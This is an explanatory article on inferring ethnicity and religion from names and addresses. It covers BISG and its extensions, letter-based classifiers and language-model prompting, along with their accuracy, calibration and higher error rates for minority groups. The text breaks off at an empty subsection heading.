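# Inferring ethnicity and religion from names: accuracy, misclassification and bias in estimated group differences

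## Why groups are inferred from names, and how error is measured

Name-based inference uses a person's name to assign them to an ethnic or religious group, or to estimate the chance that they belong to each group. Many methods also use where the person lives. Researchers, regulators and journalists use it when their records contain names but no ethnicity or religion, and they want to know whether groups fare differently, such as whether lenders refuse one group more often or whether one group votes less. It works because names often reflect ancestry, language and religion, and it makes errors when they don't. In the 2000 US census, about 73% of people with the surname Smith were non-Hispanic White and 22% were Black. A borrower named Smith is therefore probably White, but that guess will be wrong for about one Smith in four.

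### Why the group is missing from the record

In US consumer lending, *§ 1002.5 Rules concerning requests for information*, published by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator of consumer credit, bars creditors from asking applicants about race, colour, religion, national origin or sex. The main exception is mortgages, where lenders have to ask so that regulators can monitor lending. A lender may also ask in order to test its own compliance. Most other lenders, including those that finance cars, hold no such data, so anyone checking them for discrimination has to get applicants' groups from another source.

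Other registers never held the information. Few US states record race on the voter file, according to *Who Gets Counted?* (2026), a study of name classification by language models and older tools. Florida and North Carolina do, but incompletely. *ℓBISG* (2026), which tests an inference method on both files, had to drop about 494,000 of Florida's 15.0 million voters (3%) and 650,000 of North Carolina's 7.2 million (9%) because their race was missing. Most member states of the European Union have little ethnic data. In *The stability of ethnic identity in England and Wales 2001–2011*, Simpson, Jivraj and Warren (2016) attribute the resistance to collecting it to secular republicanism and the memory of fascist governments that targeted people by religion. In South Asia the missing variable is usually religion. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi (2020), in *It's All in the Name*, note that religion is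 a salient social division there but that fine-grained data on it remain scarce.

People infer groups from names mainly to fill these gaps. Health researchers infer ethnicity for patients whose administrative records lack it, so that they can compare care and outcomes. Election researchers infer the race of registered voters to compare turnout. In lending, the CFPB's *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity* (2014) described how the agency used BISG, a method that combines surname and neighbourhood, to look for racial gaps in non-mortgage credit. By April 2026 the agency had decided to stop using statistical tests for unintended discrimination, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule* (2026). Auditors of automated decisions also want inferred groups to look for racial gaps. *Assessing Disparate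 Impact for Machine Learning Credit Scoring Models* (2021) applied BISG to about half of the US credit population to test whether its estimates could replace actual race and ethnicity in such an audit. In South Asia, researchers infer religion to measure inequality between religious communities.

### Identity, perception and ancestry

A name can be used to infer a person's identity, how others perceive them, or their ancestry. Identity is the group the person states when asked. Perception is the group other people place them in on seeing them or reading their name. Ancestry is the population the person descends from. For example, a woman might have three English grandparents and a Pakistani grandfather whose surname she inherited. Her ancestry is mixed, but she may tick "White British" on a form, and a recruiter who reads her application may assume she is Pakistani. A method that labels her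 Pakistani would then match the recruiter's perception but not her stated identity.

Which of these matters depends on the research question. A loan officer who sees only an application form cannot discriminate on an identity that the form does not disclose, so a study of the officer's conduct needs to measure how the officer perceives applicants. A study of how many members of a group vote needs to measure identity, and a study of inherited disease needs to measure something closer to ancestry.

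Most validation studies test how well a method predicts the way people identify themselves. The most common benchmark for methods that combine surname and address is voter files on which people state their own race at registration, according to *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026), which itself samples 10,000 voters from Florida and North Carolina. A good score on such a file is weak evidence that a method captures how employers or lenders see people. Some of the "errors" in these studies may also be correct about a person's descent or how others perceive them.

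The ethnic identity people report sometimes differs from their ancestry, and not at random. Simpson and colleagues cite work by Kesler and Schwartzman on the children of immigrants to Britain. Children from better-off families chose "White British" more often than other children with the same country of origin, while people who had done well themselves were more likely to claim a minority identity. In the United States, Lieberson and Waters found that White residents gave simpler answers to the census question on ancestry as they got older.

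Records that look like self-reports can also contain other people's perceptions. Staff of England's National Health Service (NHS) sometimes enter a patient's ethnicity without asking, and the record does not show when they did so, according to Razieh, Powell and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the quality of ethnicity data recorded in health-related administrative data sources*. US lenders that test themselves must tell applicants that, where applicable, they will fill in missing answers from "visual observation or surname". Validating a surname method against entries like these would partly mean comparing it with other guesses based on surnames.

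### How steady is the self-reported group?

These tests treat self-reported group as the truth, so its reliability limits what they can establish. England has unusually good evidence on this because statisticians there can link a person's census form to their hospital, school and therapy records. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) did this for the 2011 Census. For each group chosen on the census form, the table gives the percentage of people whose other record puts them in the same group, counting only those with a stated ethnicity in that record.

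| Group in the 2011 Census | Hospital records | School records | Talking-therapy records |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 98.7% | 98.9% | 98.9% |
| Asian | 87.9% | 93.0% | 88.8% |
| Black | 84.7% | 93.6% | 85.7% |
| Mixed | 36.9% | 73.5% | 50.3% |
| Other | 27.5% | 32.4% | 30.7% |

Overall agreement on these five groups is 96% to 97%, and most of that comes from the large White group. Hospitals recorded 39% of the people who called themselves Mixed as White, slightly more than they recorded as Mixed. School records matched about twice as well for Mixed pupils. Under the guidance, schools must take the answer from the parent or pupil and never ascribe one, whereas hospitals have some exceptions. This may explain part of the difference, but school records cover only children, so the comparison is imperfect.

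Disagreement grows with finer categories. Simpson and colleagues describe an earlier match of 6.7 million schoolchildren, in which the school record and the census gave different categories for 13%. The two sources agreed for 95% of White British children, 83% of Black African, 77% of Black Caribbean and between 54% and 62% of each of the three specific Mixed groups. ONS puts disagreement in school records at 7.6% with similar categories. The 13% appears to include children with a missing school entry, whom ONS leaves out.

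Results for Census 2021 look similar. Razieh and colleagues linked it to four sets of NHS records, the largest covering 47.8 million people. Overall agreement on 18 groups ranged from 86.4% in hospital records to 92.4% in therapy records. Their figures by group measure agreement in the opposite direction to those in the table, as ONS explains in its own release of the comparison. They give the percentage of people in each health-record group who chose the same group in the census. By that measure, agreement was at least 96% for White British people, 93% for Bangladeshi, 87% for Pakistani, 83% for Indian and 80% for Chinese. For Black African and Black Caribbean people it was between 70% and 86%. It was at most 19% for "Other Black" and at most 6% for Gypsy or Irish Traveller.

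People sometimes change the ethnicity they report, so clerks don't account for all of these discrepancies. Simpson and colleagues followed about 419,000 people from the 2001 census to the 2011 census and found that 4% had changed category. Of those who were White British in 2001, 98.8% were still in the equivalent category ten years later. The figure was 96.5% for Bangladeshi people, 91.9% for Pakistani, 88.0% for Indian, 83.1% for Black African, 81.1% for Black Caribbean and 73.8% for White Irish. Fewer than 60% stayed in the "White and Asian" and "White and Black African" categories.

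Few of these people seem to have changed how they see their identity. In a survey three months after the 2011 census, 5.3% of adults who answered for themselves gave a different answer from the one on their census form, so answers change about as much in a few months as in a decade. Simpson and colleagues attribute only 5–10% of the changes between censuses to a conscious shift of identity. About 19% involved an answer that the census office had imputed because the form was blank, and another 10–15% arose because a different member of the household had filled in the form. They estimate the largest share, 38–53%, by subtracting the other causes, and attribute it to people who fit more than one category.

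They conclude that neither census is more valid than the other. A name-based method therefore cannot be expected to match self-reports more closely than people match their own earlier answers. White British and Bangladeshi people answer consistently enough for a good method to be distinguished from a bad one. For Mixed and "Other" groups, a low score may be due as much to inconsistent self-reports as to the method.

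### One thousand people in a confusion matrix

A confusion matrix is a table that crosses the group a method assigns with the group people report. The CFPB published the counts for a real one. It took 190,435 mortgage applicants who had reported their race and used BISG to compute each applicant's probability of being non-Hispanic Black. Suppose an analyst labels as Black everybody with a probability of at least 80%, a threshold that some practitioners use. Scaled down to 1,000 applicants, the result is this:

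| | Labelled Black | Not labelled Black | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported Black | 24 | 38 | 62 |
| Reported another group | 3 | 935 | 938 |
| Total | 27 | 973 | 1,000 |

Five measures come out of the four inner cells.

- Overall accuracy is the fraction of all people whom the method places correctly: (24 + 935) / 1,000, or 96%.
- Sensitivity is the fraction of true members whom the method labels as members: 24 / 62, or 39%.
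- Specificity is the fraction of non-members whom the method labels as non-members: 935 / 938, or 99.7%.
- Positive predictive value is the fraction of people labelled as members who are members: 24 / 27, or 89%.
- Negative predictive value is the fraction of people labelled as non-members who are non-members: 935 / 973, or 96%.

So a method with 96% accuracy has missed 38 of the 62 Black applicants. Accuracy is high because it mostly depends on how the method classifies the other 938 of the 1,000 people, who are not Black. An analyst who labelled nobody as Black would be 94% accurate. The CFPB's counts for American Indian and Alaska Native applicants are a more extreme example. There were 248 of them, but only six people met the 80% threshold, and only one of those six had reported belonging to the group. Accuracy is 99.9% and sensitivity is 0.4%.

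Accuracy also barely changes with the choice of threshold. If the analyst lowers the threshold for classifying applicants as Black from 80% to 50%, sensitivity rises from 39% to 60% and positive predictive value falls from 89% to 73%, while accuracy stays at 96%. Sensitivity can be good when positive predictive value is poor, or the reverse. Both can also be poor. Hospital records in England listed 27.5% of the people who chose "Other" in the census as "Other", and only 8.6% of the people listed as "Other" had chosen it in the census. The predictive values also depend on the minority share, the fraction of the population that belongs to the group, even when sensitivity and specificity stay fixed.

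These figures exclude people for whom a method gives no answer. The CFPB left out 12% of the 216,798 applications it started with, almost all because the surname was not on the census list. Language models can leave far more people unlabelled. In *Who Gets Counted?*, Anthropic's model Haiku labelled only 50.5% of the North Carolina voters. Of those labels, 89.3% were correct, the highest share of any tool in the comparison, but its accuracy across all the voters was the lowest, at 45.1%.

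### Hard labels, group probabilities and calibration

The matrix above requires a hard label, a single group for each person. BISG produces a group probability, the estimated chance that a person belongs to a given group. The CFPB gives the example of two people whose probabilities of being Black are 82% and 53%. An 80% threshold treats the first as certainly Black and the second as certainly not Black. This discards information, and a high threshold also undercounts the group. The 80% threshold labels 5,210 applicants as Black, although 11,871 had reported that they were.

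The alternative is to add up the probabilities, so that two people with a probability of 50% each count together as one. This gives 14,262 Black applicants, which is much closer than the count from hard labels but still 20% too high, because BISG was not calibrated for these applicants. A method is calibrated if, among people to whom it gives a 70% probability of membership, about 70% are members, and likewise at every other level. BISG's probabilities were too high in every band. Among applicants with a probability between 50% and 60%, 44% had reported being Black. Among those with a probability between 80% and 90%, 81% had, compared with an average probability of 85%.

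The CFPB suggests that the cause is BISG's use of census proportions, since Black people made up 12% of US adults but only about 6% of mortgage applicants. If that is right, the same probabilities could be well calibrated for the general population but not for mortgage applicants, so a calibration check on one set of records does not show that the probabilities are calibrated for another.

A useful method must also separate members of a group from non-members, which calibration does not guarantee. A method that gave every applicant a 6.2% probability of being Black would be perfectly calibrated but useless, because it would not distinguish between applicants. Analysts measure separation with the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen member of the group has a higher probability than a randomly chosen non-member. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores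 1. BISG scored 0.95 for Black applicants and 0.68 for American Indian and Alaska Native applicants. It therefore ranked applicants well by their probability of being Black, although it overstated that probability for Black applicants. An analyst can correct such an overstatement with a validation sample, a subset of records with known self-reported groups, but rescaling the probabilities cannot fix a poor ranking.

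## How a name is turned into a group label or probability

Methods for inferring a person's group from their name differ mainly in the data they need. A surname list has to be compiled by someone who knows which names are typical of a group. Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG) needs census tables that give the group make-up of each surname and each neighbourhood. Classifiers that read a name letter by letter need a large file of people whose names and groups are known, while a large language model needs only a prompt.

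### Lists of distinctive surnames

The simplest method is to compile a list of surnames typical of a group, then label everyone in a register who has one of those surnames as a member and everyone else as a non-member. Researchers published such lists for American Jews in 1983, for Asian Americans in 2000, and for South Asian and Chinese people in health records in 2010, according to *ℓBISG*. The surnames can come from surveys, genealogical records, the membership rolls of community organisations, or obituaries from funeral homes that serve one group.

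A good list contains names that are distinctive, meaning most people who have them belong to the group, and common, meaning many members of the group have them. Distinctive names give the list a high positive predictive value, and common names give it a high sensitivity. Adding a name often raises sensitivity but lowers positive predictive value. A list of Asian surnames will find many more Asian people if it includes Lee. But according to HowManyOfMe's *How Common Is the Last Name Lee?*, which reproduces figures from the 2020 Census, only 43.9% of Americans named Lee are Asian or Pacific Islander, so the list would mislabel more than half of them.

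Surname lists work better for some groups than for others. In Florida's voter file, nearly all Hispanic surnames are distinctive and many are common. Most Asian surnames are also distinctive, with Lee as the main exception. Black surnames are less distinctive because Black and White Floridians share many of them. Groups also differ in how many names a list needs. The ten most common surnames among Hispanic people cover 14.2% of the Hispanic population, compared with 4.4% for the equivalent ten among White people, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *List of Top 15 Last Names in the United States Has Changed* (2026). A Bureau geographer attributes the higher Hispanic share to the most common Hispanic surnames coming from a single language.

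A filter produces hard labels, so it treats a person named Lee the same as a person whose surname belongs almost entirely to one group. It also classifies everyone with an unlisted name as outside the group, even if the name is only a spelling variant of a listed one.

### Combining surname and neighbourhood

BISG calculates group probabilities from a surname table, which shows what percentage of people with each surname belong to each group, and a neighbourhood table, which shows the group make-up of each census block, tract or county.

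In the United States, both tables come from the census. The latest surname table covers the 156,621 last names that occurred at least 100 times in the 2020 Census, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Frequently Occurring First Names and Last Names in the 2020 Census* (2026). About 90% of the population has one of these names. To protect privacy, the Bureau distorts the counts, which makes some negative. It removes the negative numbers from the main files but keeps them in a version for researchers.

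BISG starts with the surname. If 44% of people named Lee are Asian, then 44% is a reasonable first estimate that a particular Lee is Asian. Learning where the person lives should raise that estimate if Asian people are concentrated there and lower it if few live there. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the size of the change. It multiplies the first estimate for each group by the chance that a member of that group lives in the neighbourhood. That chance is proportional to the group's share of the neighbourhood divided by its share of the country. Each group therefore gets a score:

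score = (group's share of people with the surname) × (group's share of the neighbourhood) ÷ (group's share of the country)

Dividing each group's score by the sum of all the scores turns the scores into probabilities that add to 100%. The formula divides by each group's national share because both tables already reflect the group's size. Without that step, it would count the size twice and make large groups look too likely.

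Bayes' rule requires the chance that an Asian person *named Lee* lives in the neighbourhood, but the two tables do not contain that figure, so BISG uses the chance for Asian people in general. This is correct only if surname and place are independent within each group, so that an Asian resident of one neighbourhood is as likely to be named Lee as an Asian resident of any other. The assumption can fail when a category contains several communities that have different surnames and live in different places. *Using Embedding Models to Improve Probabilistic Race Prediction* (Dasanaike and Imai, 2026) gives the example of Chinese, Korean, Japanese and Vietnamese Americans.

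### A worked example: Lee in two neighbourhoods

The first two columns of figures below are from the 2020 Census. The last column is the ratio of the two, and each group's share of a neighbourhood is multiplied by it to account for the surname.

| Group | Share of people named Lee | Share of US population | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 33.2% | 57.8% | 0.58 |
| Black | 15.3% | 12.1% | 1.26 |
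| Hispanic | 2.5% | 18.7% | 0.14 |
| Asian | 43.9% | 5.9% | 7.44 |
| American Indian or two or more races | 5.1% | 4.8% | 1.05 |

In an invented city district, 70% of residents are Black, 20% are White and 2% are Asian. In an invented suburb, 75% are White and 10% are Asian. For the city district, the score for Black is 70 × 1.26, or about 88, the score for Asian is 2 × 7.44, or about 15, and the score for White is 20 × 0.58, or about 12. All five scores add up to about 118.5, so the probability that a Lee who lives there is Black is 88.3 / 118.5, or 74.5%.

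| Group | City district: residents | City district: a person named Lee | Suburb: residents | Suburb: a person named Lee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 20% | 9.7% | 75% | 34.1% |
| Black | 70% | 74.5% | 3% | 3.0% |
| Hispanic | 5% | 0.6% | 8% | 0.9% |
| Asian | 2% | 12.6% | 10% | 58.8% |
| American Indian or two or more races | 3% | 2.7% | 4% | 3.3% |

An analyst who assigns each person to the most probable group would label every Lee in the city district Black and every Lee in the suburb Asian. About 41% of the suburb labels would be wrong, according to BISG's own probabilities. Asian people are only a tenth of the suburb's residents, but the surname raises the probability that a Lee there is Asian to 59%. In the city district, the surname multiplies the Asian share by the same factor of 7.44 before rescaling, but the share starts at 2%, which is too low for Asian to become the most likely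 group.

A more distinctive surname still leaves some uncertainty. Among people named Washington, 83.6% are Black and 5.8% are White, according to Name Census' *Washington*, which also uses the 2020 figures. The same calculation raises the probability that a Washington is Black to 99% in the city district and lowers it to 58% in the suburb, because so few Black people live there.

The date of the surname table also matters. In the 2000 Census, White people were the largest group among people named Lee, at 40.1%, followed by Asian people at 37.8%. An analyst who applied the 2000 table to a current register would start with the wrong largest group for that name.

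### Adding first names

BISG ignores first names, so two people with the surname Lee in the same neighbourhood get identical probabilities. A 2018 extension by Voicu, Bayesian Improved First Name Surname Geocoding (BIFSG), adds a multiplier for the first name. This multiplier is each group's share of people with that first name divided by the group's share of the country's population, as for the surname.

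Adding the first name can reverse the result. In the suburb above, a person named Lee is about 1.7 times as likely to be Asian as White. Suppose that 85% of people with this person's first name are White and 1% are Asian. The first name multiplies the score for White by 85 / 57.8, or 1.47, and the score for Asian by 1 / 5.9, or 0.17. The person is now about five times as likely to be White as Asian.

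BIFSG assumes that first name, surname and place are independent within each group. That is probably false for Asian Americans, since different communities have their own typical pairings of first name and surname. The census tables cannot correct this because they count first names and last names separately, as the U.S. Census Bureau's *Most Common First Names and Last Names in the 2020 Census* (2026) explains, and include no combinations of the two.

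The US Census Bureau did not publish data on first names by race until April 2026, so most applications had used surnames alone. Some researchers took first-name data from the voter files of six Southern states. The Bureau's new table covers 53,615 first names, held by about 91% of the population.

First names help most in identifying Black Americans, who share many surnames with White Americans. Among Florida voters, BISG correctly identified 48.8% of Black voters using surname and county, and 67.0% when first and middle names were added. In North Carolina, the figure rose from 53.1% to 65.2%.

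### When the surname is not in the table

About one American in ten has a surname too rare for the census table. For these people, the usual practice is to substitute the national make-up for the missing surname figures. Every multiplier is then 1, so the probabilities match the make-up of the neighbourhood. A person with an unlisted Vietnamese surname in a 90% White suburb gets a 90% probability of being White, even if any reader would recognise the name as Vietnamese.

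Dasanaike and Imai measured how often this happens among two million voters in Florida and North Carolina. They report that the table lacks the surnames of 16% to 18% of Asian voters, 10% to 12% of Hispanic voters and 6% to 11% of White voters. The Hispanic figure looks too low. Their own breakdown by group puts Hispanic voters at 31% of the people with unlisted surnames, but only 10% of those with listed ones. Working back from it gives the following shares of each group with an unlisted surname:

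- Hispanic: 30%
- Asian: 19%
- White: 10%
- Black: 8%

Either way, the table covers a smaller share of Asian voters than of White voters, and if the breakdown is right, it covers the smallest share of Hispanic voters. This is because the table omits surnames that occur fewer than 100 times, including many from immigrant communities. Double surnames may also contribute, since the examples Dasanaike and Imai give of Hispanic voters with unlisted surnames are all hyphenated, such as Martinez-Vega. For Hispanic and Asian voters with unlisted surnames, BISG barely did better than a method that ignores both name and address.

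Their remedy, embedding-powered BISG (eBISG), estimates the missing surname figures from similar names. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a piece of text, built so that similar texts get similar numbers. Dasanaike and Imai used a public embedding model to turn each listed surname into 1,024 numbers, then trained a neural network to predict the surname's group make-up from those numbers. For an unlisted surname, the BISG formula uses the network's estimate instead of the national make-up. Listed surnames keep their census figures.

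A second version adds a network trained on the census table of first names. A third uses the first, middle and last name together, so it can learn that the same first name may indicate a different race depending on the surname. The census tables list first names and surnames separately and don't show how they combine, so Dasanaike and Imai trained this version on two million voters from Alabama, Georgia, Louisiana and South Carolina who had stated their race.

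They tested all the versions on one million voters from Florida and one million from North Carolina. One test compared each group's estimated share of each census tract with its true share. The table below gives the average error in percentage points among voters with unlisted surnames.

| Group and state | Standard BISG | Surname embedding | Full-name embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| White, Florida | 12.20 | 11.29 | 7.49 |
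| White, North Carolina | 13.69 | 11.82 | 7.64 |
| Black, Florida | 6.08 | 5.43 | 5.12 |
| Black, North Carolina | 9.98 | 9.59 | 5.32 |
| Hispanic, Florida | 8.12 | 7.28 | 5.34 |
| Hispanic, North Carolina | 12.24 | 9.58 | 3.03 |
| Asian, Florida | 5.25 | 4.21 | 2.73 |
| Asian, North Carolina | 6.15 | 5.46 | 2.75 |

The surname embedding alone helps modestly by this measure. Most of the gain comes from the full-name version, which needs voter files as well as census tables. The full-name version is weaker for Hispanic voters in Florida, probably because the four training states have proportionally fewer Hispanic voters, and it does not improve results for American Indian voters. The improvement is much smaller across all voters because most keep their census figures. In North Carolina, for example, the error for Hispanic voters falls from 4.54 to 3.96 points.

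### Classifiers that read the letters

Another way to handle rare names is to classify them by spelling instead of looking them up in a surname table. Surnames that end in "dez" are often Hispanic, and names that begin with "zh" are more likely to be Chinese. A letter-based classifier learns many such patterns from a list of people whose names and groups are known.

Ethnicolr, which Sood and Laohaprapanon introduced in 2018, uses a recurrent neural network trained on Florida's voter file. The network processes a name one letter at a time, keeping a running numerical summary of the letters so far, then converts the final summary into a score for each group. During training, an algorithm compares these scores with each voter's stated race and adjusts the network to reduce the error. Because the network doesn't look up whole names, it can score any spelling, including names absent from its training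 file.

Other tools vary this design. Rethnicity (2022) processes each name both forwards and backwards, and its developer rebalanced the training data so that small groups counted for more. NamePrism (2017) was trained on 74 million names from email and social media data and sorts people into 39 nationality groups. More recent classifiers take a language model already trained on general text and train it further on names.

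*Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records* (Dasanaike, 2026) reports that these tools are about as accurate as BISG on US racial categories. Ethnicolr's positive predictive value, averaged over the groups with equal weight, is about 75%. The main drawback is that a classifier can recognise only the groups in its training file and learns the naming habits of the population that file covers. To study caste in India or religion in Lebanon, a researcher would need another large file with the right labels.

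### Prompting a language model

A large language model's training text includes books, news and web pages that mention people by name alongside their ethnicity, nationality or religion. Researchers can therefore ask it for a person's group without giving it labelled examples. In the standard prompt, Dasanaike tells the model to act as an expert in American onomastics, the study of names. Dasanaike then gives the person's full name and county, lists the permitted categories, and asks for one category with no explanation.

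Dasanaike tested language models and BISG on 10,000 voters from Florida and 10,000 from North Carolina, with 2,500 from each of four racial groups in each state. In the first results, from January 2026, the language models were given full names, while BISG used only surname and county. Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash classified 83.8% of the Florida voters correctly, compared with 68.2% for BISG.

That comparison favoured the language model, because it was given more of each name. The October version, *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research*, added a fairer comparison by giving BISG first and middle names too. This raised BISG's accuracy in Florida to 78.0% and cut Gemini's lead from 15.6 points to 5.8. The table combines results from the two versions and gives the sensitivity for each group, with OpenAI's GPT-4o as a second language model.

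| State and group | BISG, surname and county | BISG with first and middle names | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Florida, White | 86.8% | 91.5% | 88.5% | 88.4% |
| Florida, Black | 48.8% | 67.0% | 72.2% | 81.7% |
| Florida, Hispanic | 88.8% | 93.1% | 91.6% | 92.3% |
| Florida, Asian | 48.5% | 60.4% | 61.6% | 72.8% |
| North Carolina, White | 85.0% | 92.9% | 88.2% | 84.4% |
| North Carolina, Black | 53.1% | 65.2% | 68.3% | 80.0% |
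| North Carolina, Hispanic | 77.0% | 81.2% | 85.7% | 84.9% |
| North Carolina, Asian | 60.5% | 74.4% | 79.6% | 84.5% |

Gemini's advantage is mainly in identifying Black and Asian voters. BISG with full names correctly identifies more of the White voters in both states, and the two methods perform similarly for Hispanic voters. The samples contain equal numbers from each group, so the overall accuracy figures do not apply to a real electorate, where White voters are the majority.

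First names account for much of Gemini's performance. It classified 69.7% of the Florida voters correctly from the surname alone, 76.0% from the surname and county, and 82.8% from the full name (first, middle and last). Adding the county to the full name raised accuracy by only one percentage point, so a language model, unlike BISG, can work on registers without addresses.

The models may have been recalling these voters instead of inferring anything from their names. North Carolina's voter file, which includes race, is freely available online, so it could have been in their training data. Florida releases its file only on request. To check this, Dasanaike also tested the models in Alabama and South Carolina, whose voter files have never been posted publicly. The test ran 35 language models, nearly all at their lowest reasoning setting, on 2,000 voters from each of the four states.

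| Method | Florida | North Carolina | Alabama | South Carolina |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BISG, surname and county | 67.4% | 69.5% | 64.6% | 62.8% |
| BISG with first and middle names | 77.8% | 79.9% | 75.2% | 70.5% |
| GPT-4o | 78.7% | 77.5% | 72.6% | 72.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 80.2% | 80.0% | 74.6% | 73.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 80.7% | 79.7% | 75.6% | 74.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 81.2% | 80.3% | 76.0% | 75.0% |

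Memorisation seems to explain little of the result. Gemini 3.0 Flash was on average 6.0 points less accurate in Alabama and South Carolina, the two states with unposted voter files, but BISG with full names, which works from tables of name frequencies, fell by the same average amount. The names in those states were probably harder to classify. Accuracy also held up for voters who registered after the models' training ended, and for synthetic names that appear in no voter file.

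The wider test also weakens the case for language models. Thirty of the 35 models beat BISG in all four states when BISG used surname and county, but only Gemini 3.8 Flash did when BISG used full names. In Alabama, only Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8 beat the full-name version. No model with fewer than 100 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) beat that version in any state.

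A stronger or newer model is not reliably better at this task. GPT-6 Luna did slightly worse than the much older GPT-4o in every state. More reasoning can also reduce accuracy. With high reasoning, GPT-5.4 mini labelled 91% of a balanced sample White and got 33% right, compared with 73% when reasoning was off. Accuracy also varies with the wording of the prompt, and ranged from 75.7% to 81.3% across six prompts on a Florida subsample in Dasanaike's January test. Researchers therefore need a validation sample to choose the model, its settings and the prompt.

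Extra information in the prompt can raise accuracy further. Including party registration brought the best result in January to 86.7%. But if a researcher then used those labels to compare the parties of Black and White voters, the comparison would partly measure the model's assumptions about how each group votes.

Language models normally return a single label, and their probabilities are inaccurate when they are available. GPT-4o can report the probability it gave to each possible answer, but in Florida those probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by 16 percentage points on average, compared with 10 points for BISG. Gemini does not report probabilities. To get better probabilities, Dasanaike had a language model label a sample of voters and then trained a simple statistical classifier on embeddings of their names. The classifier's probabilities were off by only 3 points on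 average, although it classified voters slightly less accurately than BISG.

### Turning a list into probabilities

*ℓBISG* introduced list-powered BISG in October 2026. The method uses surname lists, as some earlier methods did, but produces calibrated probabilities from them. It is meant for groups with no surname table, which includes most ethnic and religious groups in most countries. Its basic form needs a list of typical names for each group and each group's share of the population in each place.

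A language model can write the surname lists. For the Florida test, Gemini 3.0 Flash wrote surnames for White, Black, Hispanic and Asian Americans. Each prompt asked for names from particular origins, such as German, or Vietnamese and Filipino, so that the lists would cover the communities within each group. The researchers ran each prompt six times, requesting 300 surnames each time, and kept the 1,000 surnames per group that appeared in the most runs. A few hundred per group were enough in Florida, but in North Carolina longer lists continued to help with the small Asian group.

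Whether a name is on a group's list is a poor measure of whether people with that name belong to the group. Gemini put Lee on the Asian list, but most Florida voters named Lee are White or Black. List-powered BISG therefore uses the lists only to sort names into clusters. A neural network learns from embeddings to predict which names are on each list, and gives every name in the register, listed or not, a score for each list. An algorithm groups names with similar scores, so Hernandez and Fernandez should end up in similar clusters even if only Hernandez is on the Hispanic list.

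At this point nobody knows what share of the people in a cluster belong to each group. The method works this out from how the cluster's frequency changes from place to place as the groups' shares change. Suppose there are only two groups, Asian and non-Asian, and two places:

- In the first place, 50% of residents are Asian and 30% of residents have a name in the cluster.
- In the second place, 10% of residents are Asian and 14% of residents have a name in the cluster.

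Let *a* be the fraction of Asian people with a name in the cluster and *b* the fraction of everyone else. The first place gives the equation 0.5*a* + 0.5*b* = 0.30, and the second gives 0.1*a* + 0.9*b* = 0.14. The only solution is *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 0.1, so half of Asian people and a tenth of everyone else have a name in the cluster.

Bayes' rule then gives the group probability. Asian people with these names make up 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%, of the first place's residents. Since 30% of residents there have such a name, the probability that one of them is Asian is 25 / 30, or 83%. For the second place, the same calculation gives 5 / 14, or 36%. Real data include many more places than unknown fractions, and a regression finds the fractions that best fit the data.

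The data allow only one answer for these probabilities if two conditions hold. First, the groups' shares must vary enough from place to place, and in different ways. Second, the share of a group's members whose surnames fall into a given cluster must be the same everywhere. This second condition is a weaker form of BISG's independence assumption. If one county's Hispanic residents mostly have Mexican surnames and another's mostly have Cuban ones, BISG's assumption fails, but the weaker condition still holds if both kinds of surname fall into the same cluster. Using clusters gives less detail, because everyone in a cluster who lives in the same place gets the same probability.

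The method works even if the lists are inaccurate. If they were random, each cluster would be equally common in every group, and the method would return the make-up of the neighbourhood, as BISG does for an unlisted surname. Better lists produce clusters that separate the groups more sharply. In one Florida comparison with 500 clusters, clustering the embeddings directly gave an average precision of 0.15 for Asian voters, and using the lists raised it to 0.25. Average precision measures how well a method ranks people, and rises towards 1 as true members move to the top. The lists made little difference for the other groups, or with more clusters.

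List-powered BISG used no surname table, but it was about as accurate and as well calibrated as standard BISG on the Florida and North Carolina voter files. The researchers also tested it on Chinese and Japanese residents in the 1900 US census and on religious sects in Lebanon.

A second version doesn't require the groups' shares in each place, but it depends heavily on the name lists. Suppose 30% of residents in one town have a name on list A and 32% have a name on list B, and in another town the figures are 10% and 64%. If everyone belongs to group A or group B, the two groups must add up to 100% in both towns, which is possible only if list A covers 50% of its group and list B covers 80%. Group A therefore makes up 60% of the first town and 20% of the second.

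This calculation requires that no member of one group has a name on the other group's list, and that each list covers its group equally well everywhere. Neither is likely for groups with a long shared history, such as people of English and Irish descent. For such groups, *ℓBISG* advises finding data on where each group lives, or merging the two groups into one.

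## Which people are misclassified, and why

Name-based inference misclassifies minorities disproportionately often. In *The Impact of the U.S. Census Disclosure Avoidance System on Redistricting*, Kenny, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021) ran BISG on 5.8 million North Carolina voters and gave each voter the most probable label. The table shows the false-negative rate (100% minus sensitivity), which is the percentage of each self-reported group that BISG placed in a different group.

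| Self-reported group | Share of voters | Surname and address | With first name | With first and middle names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 70% | 7.5% | 5.4% | 3.9% |
| Black | 22.5% | 29.1% | 23.4% | 20.4% |
| Hispanic | 3.4% | 30.3% | 28.2% | 25.2% |
| Asian | 1.5% | 36.2% | 29.2% | 22.8% |
| Other | 2.4% | 75.1% | 69.8% | 64.2% |
| All voters | 100% | 15.1% | 12.1% | 10.0% |

Using only surname and address, BISG missed 29.1% of Black voters. Adding first names cut that to 23.4%, and adding middle names as well cut it to 20.4%. Among voters labelled Black, the share who had reported another group also fell, from 23.6% to 12.6%. But errors fell proportionally more for White voters, so Black voters went from about four times as likely as White voters to get the wrong label with surname and address to about five times as likely with full names.

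BISG missed more Black voters in Dasanaike's North Carolina test than in Kenny and colleagues' test, probably because Dasanaike's used the voter's county and theirs used the census block, a much smaller area. Kenny and colleagues' first-name and middle-name tables also came from the voter files of six Southern states, apparently including North Carolina, which may have made their results look better.

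### Surnames shared by Black and White Americans

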